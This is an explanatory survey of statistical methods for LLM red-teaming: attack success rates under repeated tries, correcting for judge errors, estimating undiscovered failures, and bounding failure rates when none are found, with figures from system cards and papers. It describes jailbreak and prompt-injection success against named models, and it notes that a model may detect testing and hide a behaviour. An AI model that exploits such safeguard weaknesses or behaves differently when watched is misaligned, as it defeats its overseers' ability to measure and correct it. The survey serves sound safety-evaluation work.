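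An attack that beats another on the first try may fall behind it after twenty, because attacks differ in how their chances of success are spread across goals. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that, on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM did better than random text changes on the first try, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

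They also propose a way to predict the success rate after a large number of tries, N, from the rate after a smaller number, n:

rate after N = 1 − (1 − rate after n) × (n/N)^α

The tester estimates α from how success varies across goals. α is small when many goals are nearly impossible. Suppose two attacks have each achieved half their goals after 100 tries, and α is 0.4 for one and 0.1 for the other. The formula predicts 80% and 60% success after 1,000 tries. In the researchers' tests, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

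*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law and finds that the exponent, the counterpart of α, drifts as the number of tries grows. The study used small open models and mostly added noise inside the model rather than to the text, so it is unclear how much the drift matters for attacks on commercial models.

All these calculations assume that the tries are independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate over many tries means little if the model keeps giving the same reply, and recommends checking how many replies are distinct. Attacks that revise a prompt after each failure also break the assumption, and their early steps can produce most of the successes. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one such attack succeeded 477 times against Fable 5, and 247 of those successes came at the first step.

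### What system cards report

Some developers now publish success rates after different numbers of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. VentureBeat compared the documents that four companies had released by spring 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after 1 and 200 attempts for coding and operating a computer. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. Google and Meta showed no results for repeated attempts.

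The table's figures come from Anthropic's cards, as reported by VentureBeat and in two articles from The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 10, 100 | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, without safeguards | 1, 200 | 17.8%, 78.6% |
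| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, without safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

(Narisetty and colleagues described the Opus 4.5 test as one on coding tasks, but The Decoder attributes it to Gray Swan's benchmark.)

Attack success rates of 0%, 17.8%, 57.1% and 78.6% are all accurate for Opus 4.6. As with Opus 4.5, the success rate rose much more slowly with repeated attempts than it would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding, and about a fifth of the computer-use attacks had still not succeeded after 200 attempts.

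It is reasonable to compare the 5.5% for Opus 4.8 with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because both figures come from the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. Comparing the 2.0% with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 after ten attempts would be risky, since a company may change its tests between models. For example, Anthropic notes in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it measured resistance to prompt injection partly on a new benchmark. The success rate also depends on the route of the attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content.

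### Goals that aren't harmful

Comparing two tests can mislead, even if their conditions match, when the requests are poor examples of harm. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them on the first try without any jailbreak. But one request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova's team read the ten on political activities and judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and clearly wouldn't in two. Several only asked whether the model could do something, so answering yes might count as a failure.

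FAR.AI checked its requests by asking the four models to label each one as harmful or harmless. In 1,439 of 1,440 cases the model labeled the request harmful or refused to rate it. Experts had also reviewed the more technical half of the requests.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or miss a real success (a false negative). If r is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

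reported rate = r × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − r) × false-positive rate

FAR.AI's staff read 600 replies to see how often its automated judge was wrong. The judge had wrongly flagged 8 of 354 unsuccessful attacks (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 successful ones (23.6%). Putting these rates into the formula and solving for r gives

r = (reported rate − 0.023) / 0.741

A reported rate of 40% therefore corresponds to a true rate of about 51%, and a reported 5% to about 3.6%. With this judge, reported rates above about 9% are too low and those below it are too high. The correction comes from 1978 work on errors in screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge. If the 40% came from 1,000 replies, the 95% interval for the true rate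 would run from about 46% to 57%.

Judge error also changes what a pass mark means. FAR.AI set the mark for a universal jailbreak at 75%, or 54 of a domain's 72 requests. At the average error rates, a jailbreak would need to work on about 98% of requests for its expected score to reach that mark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a formula for adjusting the mark, which would lower it here to about 58%, or 42 of 72.

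The problem is worst in biology, where the judge missed 20 of 60 real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would be credited with only 48 on average and would usually fail the test. This weakens FAR.AI's finding that random search produced no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The misses probably aren't spread evenly, though, because ten expert-chosen biology jailbreaks passed on the earlier Grok 4.3.

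A correction worked out on one model may not suit another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a correction assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. FAR.AI reports that differences between models don't affect its ranking, and the judge missed similar shares of successes on Grok 4.3 (23.0%) and Gemini (24.7%). But the sample contained no real successes against Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so the judge's miss rate on those is unknown. For Grok and Gemini, the researchers chose roughly equal numbers of replies that the judge had passed and failed. Where successes are rarer than in this sample, the judge's true miss rate may be higher than the measured rates.

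The correction is also unreliable for weak judges. If a judge correctly labels only 60% of successes and 60% of failures, the formula divides by 0.2, which multiplies any error in the reported rate by five.

The choice of judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. A judge can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate on both models. In an example Chouldechova and colleagues constructed, two models both fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, but the reported rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each model.

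False positives also accumulate over repeated tries, as they can with Wei and colleagues' detector. If FAR.AI's 2.3% false-positive rate applied independently to each reply, a model that never gave a harmful reply would still appear to fail on 90% of goals after 100 tries at each. Hughes and colleagues therefore read every reply that their judge flagged. This removes false positives but can't recover successes that the judge missed.

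### One exploit or a rate

A software red team rarely needs these calculations. If an exploit gives access to a locked system and someone else can repeat it on the same version, the system is vulnerable, however many earlier attempts failed. Some exploits, such as those that depend on a race condition, work only occasionally, which makes them less useful to an attacker, but the flaw still exists.

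With language models too, one successful attack is enough to show that a certain kind of failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism. If a tester gets complete, correct instructions for making a nerve agent, the developer has a reason to act without waiting for a success rate. That one result doesn't show how often the model fails or whether a competitor's model is worse.

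An attack success rate is the right measure of how often an attack will work, provided the rate is based on as many tries as the attacker would get. Suppose an attacker hides instructions on a web page that 10,000 agents each read once. If the attack has a 2% chance of working on each agent, it will hijack about 200 of them, so the single-try rate is the relevant one. An attacker who spends weeks on one company's agent can try again after every failure, so the success rate after hundreds of attempts is a better guide to that company's risk.

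A developer can also use attack success rates to check a fix, after confirming that the judge is equally accurate on both versions, if the requests and number of tries stay the same. Comparing kinds of harm is harder. If a model complies with 30% of fraud requests and 10% of hate-speech requests, the difference may only mean that the fraud requests were easier. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such a comparison meaningful if both sets represent the harmful requests that people send to the deployed system. The rates then show which kind the system complies with more often in ordinary use, though a determined attacker may still find the other kind easier to obtain.

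## What testing shows about failures it did not find

An attack success rate describes only the attacks a red team tried, but anyone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know about the failures the team missed. A team that found many failures can estimate how many kinds remain from the kinds it rarely saw, while one that found none can only estimate how common failures could be and still not appear in its tests.

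### Estimating how many kinds remain

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing a program to trapping insects in a rainforest. Ecologists catch some species hundreds of times and others only once, and they want to know how many species they never caught. People who run fuzzers have the same problem, with each test input corresponding to a trapped insect and the program's behaviour on that input corresponding to its species. Testers can therefore borrow methods that ecologists have developed over three decades.

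These methods depend on the rare species. Finding one beetle species 500 times reveals almost nothing about which species are missing. But if many species have turned up exactly once, there are probably others, slightly rarer, that by chance have not turned up at all.

Alan Turing devised the simplest such estimate while breaking the Enigma code during the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is

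chance that the next find is a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the total number of finds.

Suppose a red team sorts 200 successful attacks on a language model into 40 kinds, 12 of which it has seen once and 6 twice. If the attacks are put in random order, the last one is of a new kind only if no other attack is of the same kind, which is true of 12 of the 200. The chance that the last attack is of a new kind is therefore 6%, and the chance for the next successful attack should be about the same. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 11% by a standard approximation.

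The 6% is the chance that the next success reveals a new kind of failure. If the 200 successes took 2,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt does so is 12/2,000, or 0.6%.

A second formula, called Chao1 after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the total number of kinds:

total kinds ≈ S + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here S is the number of kinds found so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. The example gives 40 + 144/12, or 52 kinds. The team has probably found at most about 77% of the kinds, but those kinds account for about 94% of the successes it can expect. Chao1 is a lower estimate because a sample can't show whether the rarest kinds number a dozen or several hundred.

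The team can also predict what it would gain by continuing. It can use another formula in Böhme's paper to estimate that 200 more successes would reveal seven or eight new kinds, and that the next success would then have about a 2% chance of being a new kind. Ecologists usually advise against predicting beyond twice the original sample size.

### How the estimates perform on software

Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and treated each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice. Dividing 447 by the number of inputs gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. Chao1, an estimator from ecology that is meant to give a lower bound, put the total at about 6,370 paths. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the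 estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate was probably about 18% too high.

The Good–Turing estimate is useful even though the fuzzer never crashed the library. Böhme counts a crashing input as a different species from a harmless one on the same path, so a first crash would be a new species. The chance that the next input causes a crash is therefore at most the chance that it reveals a new species, which was about 7 in a million after 12 hours.

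In a larger experiment, Böhme ran the fuzzer ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours each time. The estimated total number of paths came within 10% of the reference value in 12 hours for four programs and in 48 hours for the other two. But the reference value was also an estimate, made after 100 hours. In a longer experiment on one of the slower programs, the XML library libxml2, the average number of paths found rose from about 7,700 at 100 hours to over 10,800 at 800 hours.

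Discovery can also seem to be over when it isn't. One fuzzing run on libjpeg-turbo levelled off at about 2,000 paths, then jumped to about 2,500 after some 65 hours. Jumps like this come when a fuzzer produces, by chance, something like the exact bytes that identify a file format, which lets it reach new code. Böhme compares such code to Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. A survey of the world's rainforests that left out the island would miss all of them.

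### Why language models strain the assumptions

The estimates assume that each kind of failure has a fixed chance of turning up. People who attack language models change those chances constantly, because they repeat attacks that work and drop the rest. Suppose the team with 200 successes uses its favourite trick 800 more times and succeeds every time. The Good–Turing estimate falls from 6% to 1.2%, even though the team has learned nothing about the kinds of failure it hasn't seen. If a team instead abandons each trick as soon as it works, most of its finds will be the only ones of their kind, and the estimate will be too high.

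Like human red-teamers, many fuzzers adapt to what they find, but Böhme found that the error this causes shrank over time, because a fuzzer changes less as it finds less. But a human red-teamer can have a new idea at any point. A new jailbreak technique may expose a whole group of failures at once, as the right file identifier does for a fuzzer.

A developer may also patch the model during a campaign, in which case the failures found earlier came from a system that no longer exists. Restarting the count for each version solves this but leaves smaller samples.

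The greatest difficulty is deciding what counts as one kind. If a stricter reviewer decided that the two finds in each of the six kinds seen twice were really different, the same 200 attacks would yield 46 kinds, 24 of them seen once and none seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate would double to 12%. Chao1 uses a different formula when nothing has appeared exactly twice, and its estimate of the total would jump from 52 to about 320. Red teams rely on categories that somebody chose, whereas a fuzzer can identify a path automatically.

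Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, discusses other limits of these estimates that matter for both software and language models. The estimates cover only failures that the tester could have produced. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find a bug that only a low battery triggers, and a team that writes only in English will miss failures that occur only in other languages. The estimates also leave out failures that the judge doesn't recognize.

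Ordinary statistics can deal with test results that vary randomly, as long as the probabilities stay the same. Results that depend on what happened earlier are harder to handle, and Böhme recommends restoring the system to exactly the same state before each test. For a chatbot, this means starting a new conversation with its memory cleared, and for an agent, it also means restoring the files and accounts it can change.

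Nobody appears to have published a Good–Turing or Chao1 estimate based on the failures a red team found in a language model, but researchers have applied similar methods to related problems. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses Good–Turing reasoning to estimate how often a machine-learning system that processes sensor data will meet conditions its existing data barely covers. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses methods for estimating unseen species to estimate how much language models know, such as how many theorems they know.

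*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) considers how the number of named failure types grows as people observe more failures. It notes that existing lists of language-model errors give only a final count, not the number of types found at different sample sizes within one fixed application. A red team that records the order and type of the failures it finds already has the data to measure this growth. If the number of types is still climbing steadily when the budget runs out, the team has good reason to think it has missed many, even if it doesn't trust an exact estimate of how many.

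### The chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect

A fuzzer's estimate describes what the fuzzer is likely to find next, which may have little to do with what customers will experience. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to people testing software before release. If s defects have each affected exactly one person, and n is the number of recorded encounters, s/n estimates the chance that the next encounter involves a defect nobody has seen.

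Judging a product by the defects people encounter in use gives more weight to common defects than counting bugs would. In the paper's example, ten defects behind an obscure settings menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. The developer also doesn't need to predict how people will use the product, because their use determines which defects turn up.

The estimate also depends on whether n counts reported defects or users. Suppose 5,000 people try a product, 300 of them each meet one defect, and 15 defects affect only one person each. The chance that the next reported defect is new is about 15/300, or 5%, while the chance that the next user meets a new defect is about 15/5,000, or 0.3%.

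The paper's upper bound, s/n, holds only on average. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, s/n averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%. But s/n was below the true chance in 47% of samples, and in 11% when there were 100 encounters. A developer who wants a safety margin has to add an allowance for sampling error, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge.

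The method needs data like automatic crash reports, which count every encounter with a defect. Public bug lists usually record each defect once, however many people it affected, so the method was tested only on simulated data. A chatbot doesn't send a crash report when it gives a harmful answer, so a developer would have to detect such answers through monitoring or user complaints, and would miss some.

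The estimate also applies only to the product as tested. If a developer fixes a common crash, users can reach code that the crash had blocked, and that code may have defects the estimate doesn't cover. The problem is worse with a language model, because fixing one failure can affect any other behaviour.

### When nothing was found

The Good–Turing estimate is useless for a red team that counts only failures and finds none, because no kind of failure has appeared exactly once and the formula gives zero. Böhme could still learn something from a fuzzer that found no crashes, because it was also finding new program paths. Language models have no obvious equivalent of paths, so the red team can base an estimate only on the number of attempts it made.

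As with repeated tries at one goal, if a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To get an upper limit on p, the team asks which failure rates would make a clean result unlikely. The usual choice is to rule out any rate at which a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

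p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for a small failure rate p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. For example, if 300 prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

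Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model fails on none of them, its failure rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, with 95% confidence. (The shortcut gives 0.58%.) A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 is well below this limit and has a 59.4% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of passing the whole test. If users sent it a million similar prompts, it would still fail about 1,000 times.

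The table gives the chance that a model passes a test with no failures, for several failure rates and test sizes.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. If a model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, a test needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding no failures below 5%. It needs 2,995 prompts if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 if it is 1 in 10,000. Ordinary test sets can therefore rule out common failures quite well, but not rare ones.

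A test that finds no failures can't set a lower limit above zero on the failure rate, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so it can't distinguish a model that fails rarely from one that never fails. Laplace's rule of succession gives a single best guess of 1/(n + 2) after n prompts with no failures, or 0.19% for 520 prompts, but it assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the test.

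The same arithmetic applies to searches for jailbreaks. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations of known tricks and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the judge made no mistakes, this shows only that fewer than about 0.3% of all such combinations work. There are over 100 million possible combinations, so as many as 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks.

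### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur also compares how well a clean result fits two possible failure rates, one twice the other. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass a 520-prompt test 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 2,000 would pass 77% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is weak evidence against it. If the two rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a pass divides the odds of the higher rate by nearly 14.

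From this, Kaur concludes that a clean result is sometimes stronger evidence than one observed failure. If the two possible failure rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result carries about 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. That is correct but less surprising than it sounds, because both results favor the lower rate. In 520 prompts, we would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower, so one failure is a fairly good result.

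How much evidence is needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator who considers both cases equally likely at first, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a clean result to reduce the odds of the worse case a hundredfold. This takes 915 prompts if the worse rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. With a maximum of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds when the worse rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for bigger tests of such rare failures and look for other kinds of evidence.

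Showing that one model fails less often than another takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. If an old model fails on 1% of prompts and a new one on 0.5%, a 520-prompt test has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. A developer may therefore have good evidence that failures are uncommon but be unable to show that the latest version is safer.

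These limits apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. A model that refuses every request in an English test may still fail often in Yoruba. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as strongly as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble what real attackers write.

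### Similar prompts and adaptive campaigns

The formulas count independent prompts, but test sets often contain many versions of the same request. If a model refuses one version it will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would. Survey researchers correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family of similar prompts, and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (completely). The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

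Suppose the 520 prompts form 52 families of ten, with ρ at 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 274, which raises the limit on the failure rate from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur warns that substituting the effective sample size is only a rough guide and recommends modelling the families directly with a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the failure rate vary between families and gives a limit of about 0.8%. If the results within each family agreed completely, the effective sample size would be only 52 and the limit would be about 5.6%.

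Sampling several replies to each prompt raises a similar problem. For Claude 2, released in 2023, Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with at least one reply more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates, with 95% confidence, that the model failed on between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts. But how often users receive harmful replies depends on the share of replies that are harmful, which the published figure doesn't show. Four affected prompts could mean anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful replies out of 1,640.

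An expert who sends 100 messages in an adaptive campaign, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100 independent ones. The messages all depend on the same person's ideas, and if those ideas are wrong for the model, all 100 may fail for the same reason. A second trial needs a different tester or a different random starting point, with nothing carried over from the first.

The result depends heavily on whether each prompt or each campaign counts as one trial. At 95% confidence, no failures in 100 independent prompts would limit the failure rate to about 3%. One unsuccessful campaign limits the chance that such a campaign succeeds to 95%, which is practically no limit. Five unsuccessful campaigns lower the limit to 45%, and it takes 29 to get below 10%. Four private firms found no qualifying jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra. If each firm counts as one trial, another firm of the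 same kind could still have up to a 53% chance of finding one.

### Trying the same procedure on an unsafe model

Counting campaigns this way greatly understates the value of expert red-teaming because it ignores the experts' skill. If a team nearly always breaks unsafe models, its failure to break a model is strong evidence that the model is safe. Medical laboratories use the same reasoning when they run a test on a positive control, a sample known to contain the disease. If the result is negative, they can't trust the test's other negative results.

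For red-teaming, Kaur defines q₁ as the chance that a procedure finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ as the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. After n independent campaigns that find nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose an expert red-teaming campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. About 4,400 independent prompts, all without a failure, would give equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. A good expert campaign can therefore be much more informative than a large test set.

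Suppose instead that the procedure finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because its judge often raises false alarms. Five campaigns that find nothing then divide the odds that the model is unsafe by only 7.6, less than one campaign with the better procedure does. If the procedure finds a failure in 90% of both groups, finding nothing is no evidence either way. Even when a red team has a high attack success rate, its null results are therefore trustworthy only if it succeeds much more often on unsafe models than on acceptable ones.

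As a positive control, a developer could red-team the same model without its safeguards, or a version trained to show the failure. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but rarely report how often their red teams succeed against them.

A positive control also has to be about as hard to break as the model under test. FAR.AI's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but missed the kind of jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute's experts found in GPT-5.6. The two weaker models were real positive controls, but success on them made the procedure look more sensitive than it was on a well-defended model. A control can also overstate sensitivity if the model under test detects the testing and suppresses a behaviour that the control shows openly.

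Kaur acknowledges several limitations of this work. The mathematics is elementary, and the main formula dates from 1983. The failure rates in the examples are assumptions, because developers publish few real ones. The eight test sets measure different things, and one of them checks whether models refuse harmless requests. The values of q₁ and q₀ are invented to show how the formula works, and q₀ is particularly hard to measure because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. The limits on what large tests can show depend on the trials being independent, and they will have to change if adaptive methods find rare failures much more efficiently than random prompts do.

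### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

Kaur's limits for test sets assume that each prompt gives a simple pass or fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that it draws a harmful reply. A prompt that the model refuses in a test may still have, say, a one-in-a-million chance of drawing one. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample follow a pattern that can be used to predict the highest in a larger sample.

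Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. With ten times as many prompts, the number of zeros in the odds has fallen by a third, from six to four. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts would have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The team can therefore foresee a serious problem before seeing any harmful reply.

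The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores. It plots each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, fits a straight line and extends it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for rare events such as floods, gives reasons to expect a straight line under fairly general conditions.

The researchers tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the models and sample sizes in their main test, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared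 with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt and checked them for a key word. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

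Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a technique called importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities. They alter the model's internal numbers to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often, collect its replies, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, if 100 of 500 replies are harmful and the original was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is 100/2,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would show no harmful replies in 500 tries about 95% of the time. Importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it requires access to the model's internals.

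Testing each request only once can miss failures that repeated sampling finds. When the researchers sent 313 harmful requests once each to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Some of this increase could come from the automated judge's false alarms, which add up over many replies.

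Rewording a request, even with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a low probability for one wording is weak evidence that another is safe. Angell and colleagues nevertheless found that estimates for a whole set of requests could predict the average and worst risks on new requests.

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real-use prompts come from the same source and differ only in number. They exclude attackers who adapt to the model's replies, and they tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude. They think the method would extend to billions of prompts, but nobody has checked this.

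*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. Its forecasts of the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word were too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

They trace the errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight well beyond the sample and that the sample includes the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's safeguards, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, but a service that receives ten billion will get about 100. If those prompts work in a way unrelated to how ordinary ones work, a forecast based on ordinary prompts cannot predict them. Böhme's fuzzer had the same problem with file identifiers.

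Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a set of training prompts into a small test sample and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the difference between the forecast and the actual result. To keep the model from becoming predictably dangerous, they allow only changes that lower a prompt's risk. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. On toxic prompts, the reduction was typically a factor of about three.

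For now, a high forecast of failure is more useful than a low one. It gives a developer a reason to strengthen a model's safeguards before anyone has seen the model fail, while a low forecast may only mean that the sample didn't include the prompts that cause failures.

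## What a red-team report should state

The limits on undiscovered failures all depend on facts that only the testers start with, such as how many prompts they sent, how similar the prompts were and which version of the model replied. Readers can't check the conclusion without these facts. Security testers have long had conventions for reporting them, and most of those conventions would work for language models too.

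### How penetration testers report

Before a penetration test begins, the testers and their client agree on rules of engagement. NIST's 2008 guide to security testing includes a template for these rules, which covers which systems the testers may attack, who takes part, when they will work, which methods they may use and whom to call if something breaks. The final report repeats the scope and describes what happened. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for businesses that handle payment cards, recommends that the report include separate statements of scope, methodology and limitations, as well as an account of the testing and its findings.

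A report on a bank's customer website, for example, might state that two testers spent ten working days on it, using two ordinary customer accounts and no source code. It would also list what the bank had ruled out, such as attacks on its mobile app, phishing of its staff and anything that might slow the site down. For each flaw, the report would give the severity, the steps to reproduce it and a suggested fix. If the testers came back a month later, they would add which flaws they could no longer exploit.

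A manager who compares this scope with the bank's list of systems will see that nobody tested the mobile app. The testers may also have worked through a published checklist, such as the Web Security Testing Guide from the nonprofit OWASP, and recorded which checks they skipped. A stated scope and a checklist don't guarantee good work. A company can still pay for a test of one unimportant server and boast about the result, but anyone who reads the scope will see that only that server was tested.

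Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, but the developer knows which versions, languages, tools and kinds of input it offers and can state which of these the testers tried.

The two kinds of report also have different readers. The bank commissioned its test and can ask the testers questions. It normally keeps the full report confidential and shows outsiders a short letter. A system card is for outsiders, who can't ask anyone what "extensive" meant, so the explanation has to be in the card.

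### What recent system cards state

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra describe attempts by outside testers to jailbreak the models. The table shows what those descriptions include.

| | GPT-5.6, private firms | GPT-5.6, UK AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra, private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Four firms, not named | The institute | Four firms, not named |
| Time | Over a month, from June 3, 2026 | Several rounds, total time not given | Not given |
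| Access | An interface that behaved like the product, the monitor's reasoning and live filter results | The monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and live filter results | A testing interface with feedback on blocking at each stage |
| Version and safeguards | Safeguards on, but changing during the tests | Safeguards on, but changing between rounds | Safeguards on, exact version not given |
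| Attempts | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Findings | Some, number not given | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | None that met OpenAI's criteria |
| After fixes | OpenAI addressed every finding before launch | OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak | No qualifying findings to fix |

The descriptions are most informative about access. Testers who can watch the filters react have a large advantage over real attackers, so it means more when they find nothing. But the descriptions omit the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell whether the four firms sent Astra a few hundred messages or a few million.

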